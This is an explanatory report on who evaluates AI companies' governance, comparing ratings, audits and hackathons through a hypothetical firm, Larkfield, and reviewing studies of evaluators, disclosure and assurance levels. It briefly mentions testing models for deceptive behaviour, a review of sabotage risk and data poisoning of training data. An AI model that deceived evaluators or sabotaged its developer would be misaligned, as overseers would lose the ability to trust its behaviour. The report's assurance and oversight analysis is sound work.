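# Who assesses AI companies, and how evaluators' backgrounds affect the reliability of their verdicts

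## What a governance assessment is and what makes it reliable

A governance assessment judges how a company manages the risks of its artificial intelligence. It covers the company's policies, decision-making, testing and disclosures to outsiders. Most of the companies assessed develop large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Customers, investors, insurers and regulators may want to know whether such a company is careful, but few of them can find out for themselves, so they rely on evaluators. An evaluator is anyone who takes part in an assessment, including professors, campaigners, consultants, former AI lab staff, civil servants and occasionally volunteers.

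How far a reader can rely on an assessment's verdict depends partly on who the evaluators are, what they know and whom they answer to. The field's vocabulary tends to obscure this. Bogen (2025) noted in *Assessing AI* that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, although the activities can differ in aim and method.

### One company, three assessments

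Larkfield, a hypothetical company, develops a language model and sells access to it. Over a year, three groups assess the company.

The first group works for a nonprofit, which recruits a panel of experts. The nonprofit's staff collect press coverage and what Larkfield has published, such as its safety policy, technical reports and executives' testimony to legislators. They also send Larkfield a questionnaire, which it is free to ignore. The panel members read the file and grade the company, and the nonprofit publishes their average grade beside those of Larkfield's competitors. The result is a rating, a published grade or score that compares companies, usually on public information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, is a current example. Because the panel sees only what Larkfield chose to show and what journalists and whistleblowers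 have revealed, it has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private.

Larkfield also hires an audit firm. An auditor is an evaluator engaged to check a company against stated criteria, usually with access to non-public information. The criteria may come from Larkfield's own promises, an industry standard or a statute such as California's SB 53. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence about an entity, evaluating it, and communicating the result to the people concerned.

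An auditor's access depends on the contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, or degrees of confidence that an audit can support. At the lowest level, the auditor spends a few weeks on one AI system and mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At the next level, the auditor spends months reading release checklists, records of decisions and logs of concerns that staff escalated, and interviews people in several departments to learn whether practice follows policy. Such an auditor could confirm that Larkfield followed its own approval procedure before a particular release, but could still miss a problem in a department outside the sample or a long-running effort to conceal something. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that the few-week version would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the longer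 one $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered only the lowest level immediately achievable.

The audit produces a report on Larkfield alone, with a scope, conclusions, reasons and recommendations. Directors and senior managers get the full text. The public may get a summary but often gets nothing. Mökander and colleagues observe that companies do not usually publish such reports.

Finally, volunteers assess Larkfield at a hackathon, a short event where people work on a common task. They score companies using a guide that the organisers supply, and most have only a search engine and a few hours. A Larkfield employee who takes part may know much more, because some events let participants score their own employer from internal information. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024) records one such event. The volunteers produce completed scoring sheets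 with notes, which vary in depth. The organisers may care less about Larkfield's score than about the faults the sheets reveal in the guide or what the volunteers learned.

So Larkfield might end the year with a C from the panel, a confidential finding that it mostly follows its release procedure, and scores from volunteers ranging from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale. These results are compatible because the evaluators looked at different evidence and answered different questions.

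### Judging a company and testing a model

An outside laboratory spends three weeks trying to make Larkfield's newest model help with cyberattacks, fails, and writes an accurate report. If the laboratory had succeeded, nobody at Larkfield would have been clearly responsible for stopping the release. The safety committee's charter allows it only to advise. The head of product sets the release date but has no mandate to weigh safety findings. The chief executive and the committee each assume that the other would block a dangerous model, but no document gives either of them the power to do so.

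The good test result is accurate, but it doesn't help with this problem. If the next model fails the same test, the company may still release it on schedule. An evaluator could have found this gap without running the model, by reading the charter and asking three people the same question. There are similar doubts about real companies. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

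Mökander and colleagues were early to distinguish governance audits, which concern the organisation that builds a model, from model audits, which concern the model's capabilities and limits, and from audits of the products that other firms build on it. Their governance auditor reviews the company's structures and quality controls, reconstructs how it developed the model, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires access to documents and staff, as access to the model alone is not enough.

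Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as if it were the whole. An evaluator who makes this mistake can judge the tested system correctly and still misjudge the company. Larkfield may run a dozen variants of its model, and the public one may be the best behaved, while no outsider examines an internal version with wider permissions. Its engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test. Its public service may have excellent security while the files that contain the model sit on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the public service's safeguards.

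Model tests are still part of the evidence in a governance assessment, but assessors ask different questions about them, such as whether the company tested before or after release, whether outsiders took part, and whether a bad result ever delayed anything. Some ratings also count test scores directly, which makes their grades easy to misread. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned its readers, many of them software buyers, that the index's scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs.

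### Who does which part

Assessing Larkfield involves six roles, which people from different professions may fill.

A governance assessment involves choosing indicators, collecting evidence, scoring, reviewing, signing and funding. Indicators are the items on which the company gets a score, such as the quality of its whistleblowing policy. Scoring means turning the evidence into a mark or a finding, and reviewing means checking the result for mistakes. Whoever signs the assessment answers for the verdict if it turns out wrong.

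| Role | Panel rating of Larkfield | Audit of Larkfield | Hackathon assessment of Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing indicators | Policy researchers at the nonprofit | Lawyers and a lead auditor, working from policies and statutes | Academics who wrote the scoring guide |
| Collecting evidence | Research assistants; Larkfield's policy staff, through the questionnaire | Security testers and former laboratory engineers | Volunteers |
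| Scoring | Professors and campaigners | The lead auditor with specialist subcontractors | The same volunteers |
| Reviewing | An editor at the nonprofit | A second auditor; Larkfield, for factual errors | The organisers, if they have time |
| Signing | The nonprofit, as publisher | The lead auditor | Often nobody |
| Paying | The nonprofit's donors | Larkfield | A sponsor |

Each role affects the verdict. If the people who choose the indicators leave out the authority to stop a release, the panel will not mark Larkfield down for lacking it. If the research assistants miss a lawsuit, the professors will grade the company without taking it into account. A panel's published biographies cover only one row of the table. In the Future of Life Institute's index, for instance, the institute's staff assembled the evidence, and SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, supplied the indicators for one of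 the six areas graded.

Auditors split the work further, because few firms employ experts in machine learning, information security, biology and corporate governance at once. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also warn that a lead auditor with clean credentials might serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. The lead auditor's signature is useful only if the lead auditor has understood what the subcontractors found.

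Readers most easily overlook the role of the payer, because the scores don't show who paid for the assessment. Larkfield pays its auditor, as companies in most industries do. The panel members and hackathon volunteers may be unpaid, but someone still pays for the staff and the room. A reader therefore needs to know both whether the scorers were paid and whether the sponsor has an interest in the result.

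### Validity, consistency and independence

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Consistency is the degree to which different evaluators give the same score to the same evidence. Independence is freedom from ties that give an evaluator a reason to favour or disfavour the company. An assessment can have any two of these qualities and lack the third.

Evaluators can agree on a score that isn't valid, meaning that it doesn't measure what its label says. Suppose an indicator labelled "protection of whistleblowers" awards a point for each of ten provisions in a company's written policy, such as an anonymous channel, a ban on retaliation and a named contact. Five evaluators with no ties to Larkfield all find ten provisions in its policy. But Larkfield also makes departing employees promise never to criticise it, and its staff all remember the engineer who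 lost her job after raising a concern. The score is a good measure of how well the policy is drafted, but a poor measure of whether an employee can safely speak.

Scores can be inconsistent even when a guide contains the right question, if it doesn't define the scale. Suppose six evaluators, again without ties, read the minutes of Larkfield's board and rate its oversight of risk from 0 to 10, with no description of what a 4 or an 8 looks like. They give 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, for an average of 6. If the board deserves a 6, the panel's average is valid, but a single evaluator's score isn't much use because it depends mostly on which evaluator gave it.

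An assessment can lack independence even when its score is correct. An auditor who owns Larkfield shares examines the company's record of incidents and gives it a 7. Two colleagues without shares examine the same record and also give it a 7, which is the correct score. But a reader who sees only the shareholder's report can't tell whether the score is honest or inflated. The auditor will also still own the shares next year, and so will have a reason to inflate the score when the record may be worse.

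A company can shape a verdict even when the evaluator has no ties to it, by controlling what evaluators may examine, ask and publish. Bogen uses independence in a wider sense that includes freedom from this control. Such limits weaken the evidence, which makes the assessment less valid.

Assessors with more access to a company are often less independent of it. Many large companies employ internal auditors, whose task, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), is to provide independent assurance over the organisation's governance. These auditors can question staff directly, but the company they check pays their salaries, and for that reason Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit alone can give outsiders credible assurance. The professor on the rating panel takes no salary from Larkfield but lacks this direct access to its staff.

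### Why agreement does not prove evaluators right

Consistency is the easiest of the three qualities to measure, because an organiser can give two people the same file and compare their marks. Validity is harder to check because it requires some knowledge of the truth, and a company's carelessness may stay hidden until an accident or a much deeper inspection exposes it. This makes it tempting to report that assessors agree and let readers assume that they are accurate.

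A little arithmetic shows the trouble. Each evaluator's score has three parts:

score = mark the company deserves + shared error + the evaluator's own error

Some errors are particular to one evaluator, who may be severe or tired. If these individual errors are unrelated, averaging the scores divides the typical error by the square root of the number of evaluators. For example, if individual errors are typically 2 points on a ten-point scale, the typical error from this source falls to about 0.8 points in the average of seven evaluators and 0.2 in the average of a hundred. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the evaluators share. If they all overrate Larkfield by 3 points, their average is 3 points too high, however many of them there are. Readers can't detect a shared error from the spread of the scores either, because adding 3 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged.

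Shared errors can come from the evidence. Under Larkfield's published policy, the safety committee can block a release, but an internal amendment last spring reduced the committee to an advisory role. Every panel member gives high marks because they have all read the same outdated policy. Shared errors can also come from the scoring guide, as with the ten whistleblowing provisions, or from discussion, if the evaluators confer before they score and defer to the most confident person. Shared training can cause them too. Seven machine-learning researchers may all look closely at Larkfield's test results and miss a clause in the committee's charter that a corporate lawyer would have noticed.

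The remedy depends on the source of the error. Evaluators from several professions may catch a mistake that comes from common training, because they are less likely to all make it. But they won't catch the outdated policy, because a lawyer, an engineer and a campaigner who read the same false sentence will all believe it. A single auditor with the committee's minutes would be more useful than all three.

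## The jobs, sectors and training of today's evaluators

As far as published studies show, nobody has made a full count of the people who assess AI companies. The nearest substitute is a rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues, from January 2026, of a few hundred full-time specialist employees. It covered non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and relied on public information about their size. METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do, had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported over 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million.

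The estimate omits most of the people who assessed Larkfield, such as the professors on the panel, the audit firm's lawyers and the hackathon volunteers. It mostly counts people who test models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outsider who had explicitly assessed a frontier company's safety culture. The governance assessment workforce is therefore much smaller than a few hundred if it means people who examine a company's management from the inside, and possibly much larger if it means everyone who has ever scored a company.

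Evaluators' training is harder still to establish, because studies record job titles more often than degrees. Readers mostly have to infer the training from the job. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives a useful list of titles and draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors.

### Where evaluators work

Non-profit evaluators do much of the specialist testing. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they include Transluce, whose staff examine models' inner workings, and SecureBio, whose staff assess biological risks. The work mainly requires skills in machine-learning research and software engineering, and SecureBio's also requires biology. METR staff have sometimes gone beyond testing. They reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, including its method, test results, deployment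 information and descriptions of safeguards. They also read the unredacted version of a safety document so they could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. They include METR, the think tank RAND, a Princeton group and AVERI, where Brundage works. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Outsiders rarely assess Chinese developers, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no third party that had tested a Chinese system before its release.

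Government institutes combine technical specialists with civil servants. The UK institute and its less well-funded American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The government employees Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had titles such as technology policy manager, adviser and research fellow, so at least some probably came from policy rather than computing. Governments tend to focus on risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. Institutes from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network in 2024, partly to run tests together.

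University evaluators in the same interviews were professors, postdoctoral researchers and data scientists. Most of the professors and postdocs presumably hold doctorates, but their job titles don't show in which subjects. Academics usually choose their own questions and publish the answers, and much of their work tests models or products for faults such as bias. Some also rate companies on public evidence. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues built the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the index as scoring developers' openness on 100 indicators. Professors also sit on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute.

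Campaign groups and newsrooms often start from a harm that somebody has suffered. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) name the American Civil Liberties Union, the non-profit Upturn and the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup among the groups that audit AI systems. ProPublica's journalists showed that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Such groups employ statisticians, data journalists and policy researchers. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital, and that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act won't be enough to bring them about. A few non-profit and independent projects rate companies rather than products, including the Future of Life Institute's index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch, which all grade published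 safety policies.

Accounting and consulting firms bring experience of checking an organisation's records. Accountants learn to sample documents, test internal controls and record the evidence behind a conclusion, all of which a governance audit requires. Consultants have more varied backgrounds. In 2022, Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed the AI ethics lead at Deloitte UK and the heads of several small consultancies, including Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA. When ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, it assessed the company's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. These methods resemble those of a governance audit, although ORCAA was auditing a product. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes algorithmic auditing as driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices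 and venture capital. Such firms have barely begun to audit the leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues list accounting and law firms as potential auditors of these developers but don't name one that does the work.

Security auditors and certification companies already check AI developers' ordinary computer security. Some leading developers hire auditors to examine them against SOC 2, a set of criteria for how service companies protect customers' data. The auditors have usually trained in information security, and some are penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission. These established checks may be the most thorough outside checks on how AI companies operate. But Brundage and colleagues consider the equivalent checks for weaknesses specific to AI, such as poor protection of the files that contain a model, far less developed.

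Insurers have a commercial reason to judge AI companies accurately, since they lose money when they underprice a risk. At an insurer, underwriters and actuaries would normally make the judgment, advised by technical specialists. There are few published examples of such assessments. Brundage's paper suggests that insurers might one day pay for audits. Two employees of the AI Underwriting Company and one from UL Solutions, a product-testing and certification company, helped write it. Their involvement shows interest in the field, but not that either company has assessed a frontier developer.

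The companies' own staff probably see more evidence than any of these outsiders. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop where several company staff spoke. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had begun as a penetration tester before moving into machine learning. Victoria Westerhoff led Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find faults, and drew on colleagues elsewhere in Microsoft and on outside experts in particular harms. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that no clear framework set out which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in what areas. Staff sometimes evaluate a competitor too, as when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. People also move between AI laboratories and outside evaluators.

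### Studies that counted or interviewed evaluators

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made the first broad attempt to find out who audits AI. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved audits or related directly to them. They interviewed leading figures, then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations and received 152 replies. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit of an AI system. Respondents could choose several roles, and 96 described themselves as researchers, 65 as advocates and three as regulators.

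In the same survey, 12 auditors said they had audited their own employer's systems, 16 had worked as contractors, and 11 had no contractual tie to the organisation they audited. An evaluator's profession doesn't determine which of these relationships they have. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, for example, audited the recruitment company pymetrics as its contractors and presented the study at an academic conference. Other researchers objected when pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit, because the company had paid for it and several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

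In 2022 one interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Nearly two-thirds of the survey's 152 respondents had not taken part in an audit, and later writers have overstated the respondents' expertise. Ojewale and colleagues, for example, describe all 152 as audit practitioners, and report that 62% used existing software tools and 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

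Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 participants at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, non-profits, newsrooms and consultancies. They also catalogued 390 tools that auditors use or could use. Many help auditors evaluate a system or manage standards, but few help them discover harms, communicate results or press for changes. Participants often adapted existing tools or built their own.

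The researchers recruited mainly practitioners from their own professional networks (convenience sampling) and added some people whom their contacts suggested (snowball sampling). This is a sensible way to learn what auditors find difficult, because it quickly reaches people with something to say. But it doesn't show how many auditors there are or how they divide among professions. About ten of the 35 participants worked in government, and most of those took part in a single group interview, so the sample is not evidence that governments employ more than a quarter of all auditors. An accountant bound by confidentiality agreements, or someone who audits in Chinese, had little chance of being invited, and nobody can calculate how much their answers would have changed the findings.

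A survey from the summer of 2026, reported in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), reached a very different group. It asked practitioners what a robustness audit should include. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The researchers invited 1,720 people they had found on LinkedIn and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They received 143 responses, about 8%, and kept 128 after removing inconsistent or meaningless ones.

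Many of the 128 respondents were beginners. About 57% were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had between one and three years. Only 42 people, about a third, said they had carried out robustness auditing or assessment, although more had done related work such as testing. The respondents agreed with the proposed requirements in 81% of their ratings, which shows that people with some knowledge of the field found the list reasonable. This agreement is weak evidence that experienced auditors would endorse the list, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn that not everyone in the sample was an experienced auditor.

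Recruitment probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. Of Ojewale and colleagues' 27 interviews, 22 were with people in North America, and many participants were directors, founders or professors. In the 2026 survey, 9% of respondents were North American, while 52% came from Asia and 19% from Africa. Depending on the study, a reader might picture the typical auditor as a research director in the United States or a young engineer in India or Nigeria. Neither study shows who assesses AI companies, because both concerned audits of AI systems. Owotogbe and colleagues did not attempt a random sample because they considered it impossible to list all robustness specialists.

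Another approach is to count evaluations instead of people. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each source from 0 to 3 for detail on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, effects on the environment and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. A 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and a 3 meant readers could properly understand what the evaluators had done. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

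Some of that gap comes from how the team found its sources. The team included developers' reports even if they covered none of the seven subjects, but it found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of those subjects and mainly kept peer-reviewed ones, which contain more detail. Also, the scores measure how fully evaluators reported their work, so a bad test described in detail can still score well.

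Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't find out what the developer paid its data labellers or how much energy it used unless the developer releases the figures. Only 8% of the developers' release reports in the study covered the labour behind data and moderation. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten representatives of model developers, one of whom said that companies often run social-impact evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Developers may therefore have little reason to collect some of the evidence they are best placed to supply.

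The study classifies developers by sector but does not count how many third-party evaluators were computer scientists, lawyers or journalists. It also excludes joint evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, because those concerned other risks, such as biological weapons.

### What readers can learn from evaluators' own reports

There is no census of evaluators, so a reader who wants to know who reached a particular verdict has to look in the evaluators' report. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 to see how much the evaluators disclosed about their work. All 20 were about frontier models rather than companies. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek wrote 13 of them, and METR, Apollo Research and government institutes wrote the other seven.

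The researchers drew up a list of what a report should disclose, using 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. Three items apply throughout a report: the justification for the methods, the assumptions and the limitations. The other six are more specific:

- who the auditors were
- what they evaluated
- how they evaluated it
- what access and resources they had
- the integrity of the process, including how the auditors were chosen and paid
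- how the work was reviewed and communicated

For each item, a report scored 0 if it contained no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that admitted nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would score 2 for review.

Reports averaged 0.86 across all nine items. They scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the auditors had evaluated (1.25), and averaged 0.75 on who the auditors were. Twelve of the 20 gave details of the auditors' expertise, meaning their knowledge of the subject and any formal credentials. Only three described the auditors' background, which includes their record as evaluators and the perspectives or social groups they represent. All three came from developers (Cohere, Meta and Google).

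The score for integrity was only 0.15. Seventeen reports scored 0 and three scored 1, and those three tended to describe contracts with people hired to provide a human baseline for comparison with the model, rather than with the core auditing team. All seven reports from outside evaluators scored 0. Readers would most want to know who chose and paid the evaluators in these seven, because the reports' value depends largely on the evaluators' separation from the developer.

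The sample was 20 hand-picked reports scored on a three-point scale, which is too coarse for fine comparisons, and practice may have changed since early 2025. But the score is so close to zero that the finding doesn't depend on such comparisons. Evaluators were also under little pressure to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, official frameworks and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and two for disclosure about access and resources. One expert they interviewed said evaluators leave out such details because they lack time or believe the technical account is enough to show the quality of the work.

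A report's wording often isn't enough to show how reliable its verdict is. Suppose two teams report that Larkfield, an AI company, tested its model adequately for help with biological weapons. One team includes two biologists who have worked in high-security laboratories, while the other consists of four software engineers who took their questions from a public test. The two reports could use the same words, and a reader who doesn't know who wrote them can't tell that the engineers may all have missed the same practical step. If Larkfield chose one of the teams after another had criticised it, the reader would also need to know that to allow for possible bias.

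Several of the experts said people currently judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their earlier work. This may work well enough among a few hundred specialists, many of whom know one another, but it is of little use to an insurer or legislator who has never heard of the evaluators.

Evaluators may reasonably object that such disclosure invades their privacy, particularly when it covers their demographic or cultural background. Staufer and colleagues answer that reports can give this information in anonymised, aggregated form. A report might state that a team of six included two biologists, three machine-learning engineers and a lawyer, and that four of them had evaluated similar systems before. This works less well for small organisations. If an organisation with 15 employees has only one biologist, colleagues and competitors will know who it is.

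But privacy does not explain the lowest score, because a report can keep the evaluators' personal details private and still state who selected the team, who paid for the work and whether payment depended on the result. Some contract terms may be commercially sensitive, and Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting those.

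## What evaluators must know for a valid verdict

Two biologists and a lawyer may be qualified to assess some of a company's claims but not others. AI companies make claims about test results, computer security, the board's powers and how they treat their staff, and few people know enough to judge more than one or two of these.

### Which knowledge each claim needs

| Claim by the company | Knowledge needed | Evidence to ask for |
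|---|---|---|
| "Our model can't help anyone build a biological weapon" | Biology, machine learning, test design | The questions, scoring rules, raw results and version of the model |
| "Our model weights are safe from thieves" | Information security, data-centre hardware | Reports of attempted break-ins, access logs, a list of every copy |
| "Our board can overrule the chief executive on safety" | Corporate law | Bylaws, resolutions, shareholder agreements, minutes |
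| "Our staff can raise concerns without fear" | Employment law, interviewing | Leaving agreements, past complaints, private interviews |
| "We have a strong safety culture" | The study of organisations, experience of hazardous industries | Interviews at several ranks, records of near misses, months of observation |

Capability tests need the most unusual mix of skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways for outsiders to confirm a developer's results. They can rerun the tests, which may expose programming mistakes, biased scoring or answers that change when a question is slightly reworded. They can review the design to see, for instance, whether an exam about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or they can check the reasoning that leads from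 the results to the decision to release. A design review won't catch programming mistakes, and rerunning a badly designed test will only reproduce its misleading result. The Forum therefore wants evaluators who know both AI and the particular danger, and design reviewers who also have expertise in evaluation.

Security specialists can judge much of the protection around model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Theft is a real danger, since Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers whose research secrets were stolen. But an ordinary security auditor may not think to look for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. If Larkfield hires one firm for computer security and another for AI safety, each may assume that the other has checked for poisoning.

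Evaluators of whistleblower protection have to look beyond the written policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. An employment lawyer would know to ask for such agreements, but finding out whether staff are frightened takes a skilled interviewer.

No single type of firm has all the knowledge an evaluator needs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares six types that could check whether developers follow their own safety policies: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. The Big Four have long experience of compliance reviews in other industries but may know very little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms know a great deal about frontier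 AI, but that knowledge doesn't prepare them to trace an approval through a company's records.

### One claim and three evaluators

Larkfield's safety committee used to be only advisory. Suppose the company has rewritten the committee's charter and now announces, "Our safety committee can halt a release." A machine-learning researcher, a corporate lawyer and an auditor each check the claim.

The researcher asks for the test reports the committee receives and the score at which it would step in. She finds that the testers used a version of the model six weeks older than the one customers received, and that engineers had since connected the model to a web browser. The committee therefore could not have known whether there was anything to halt. She has never had reason to doubt a charter, so she assumes the committee really has the veto this one gives it.

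The lawyer doubts the committee's veto, so he asks for the board resolution behind the charter, the company's bylaws and the terms on which committee members serve. He concludes that the veto is genuine, but that the chief executive appoints the members and can dismiss them without giving a reason. He also notices that the charter defines a release as making a model available to customers, which leaves out use by Larkfield's own staff. This may look like ordinary drafting to him, but the researcher would have seen that the omission matters, because a model that writes much of the company's code can do damage before any customer uses it.

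The auditor compiles her own list of the year's releases from the deployment logs, because a list from the committee would omit any release that had bypassed it. She finds 14. Twelve have an approval dated before the launch, and one has an approval dated two days after. The last has none, because the product team had classed the model as a minor update. She also sees from the minutes that the committee has never refused a release, which could be because the company never brings it a dangerous model or because people are afraid to refuse one. She can report the two lapses with confidence, but she can't tell whether any of the 12 models approved before launch should have been stopped.

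Together they could write that the committee can halt most public releases, but only if the chief executive tolerates it and someone gives the committee current test results. None of them could have written this alone, and it is a much weaker claim than Larkfield's announcement.

Some real cases also need a division of labour between careful readers and people with technical knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. A careful reader can find both facts in company documents. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company, but a reader needs some technical knowledge to see why the order matters.

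### How access limits expertise

All three evaluators at Larkfield had internal records. If they had seen only the company's website, their training would have made much less difference.

Suppose two companies follow the same ten good practices, but one publishes nine of them and the other publishes three. A panel of experts reading only public documents might score them 9 and 3 out of 10, because the scores partly measure disclosure. Better experts would judge the published practices more accurately, but they still wouldn't know about the seven that the second company didn't publish.

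Some of the institute's indicators deliberately measure disclosure. Ten of its 37 belong to a category called information sharing, and one of those gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. Other indicators use disclosure as a proxy. Companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting model weights, so the institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade, and the published results can't be used to separate these explanations.

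Evaluators have particular trouble when companies don't disclose information. When the institute's reviewers assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation. An auditor with a contract is in a stronger position. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

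The four AI Assurance Levels define how much an auditor may conclude from a given amount of access. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system; written statements and talks with key staff | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
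| 2, moderate | Months; decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments, deeper access to systems | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
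| 4, very high | Permanent checks that assume the company may be cheating; several separate teams, surprise inspections, tests of hardware | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; hardware compromised before delivery |

A level 1 auditor examining Larkfield's veto could report only that the charter contains it and that senior staff describe it the same way. A level 2 auditor could check it against a sample of releases. A level 3 auditor would follow the committee's decisions as it made them, could assess safety culture across departments, and would probably discover a release that Larkfield had hidden from the committee. She could still be fooled if Larkfield had tampered with the monitoring she relied on. Level 4 is designed for companies that might go that far, and Brundage and colleagues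 have arms-control treaties in mind for it.

The levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe a company is, so an auditor could reach a level 3 conclusion that a company's safeguards are terrible. Levels 3 and 4 were largely aspirations in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of that year, and thought that level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if people invested heavily. They guessed that each of the upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

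Evaluators with more access also need more expertise. An auditor with a thousand pages of internal records has to work out who wrote each document and what the writer stood to gain from it. Someone who has never worked in an AI company may mistake a routine formality for a serious safeguard.

### Whether training and team make-up change the findings

There is little good evidence on whether better-trained evaluators find more problems, though it seems obvious that they would. The best large study is of factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Most of the factories whose industry they could identify made clothing or accessories. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers obeyed rules on child labour,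 wages, working hours, fire safety and similar matters.

The researchers counted the violations in each audit, 6.5 on average, and asked whether the count varied with the auditors' length of service, education, in-house training, sex and earlier visits to the factory. Comparing different audits of the same factory helped them tell a strict team from a bad factory. They also controlled for the number of auditors, the year, whether the visit was a surprise and who paid, which mattered too. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending its best-trained staff to the worst factories.

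| Difference between teams | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| One more in-house training course, for the team's most trained member | About 2% more (0.14 of a violation) |
| All women instead of all men | About 6% more (0.35) |
| Men and women instead of all men | About 7% more (nearly 0.5) |
| A member who had audited the factory before | About 4% fewer (0.3) |
| Longer service at the auditing company | More, but with diminishing gains |
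| A member with a graduate degree | No statistically significant difference |

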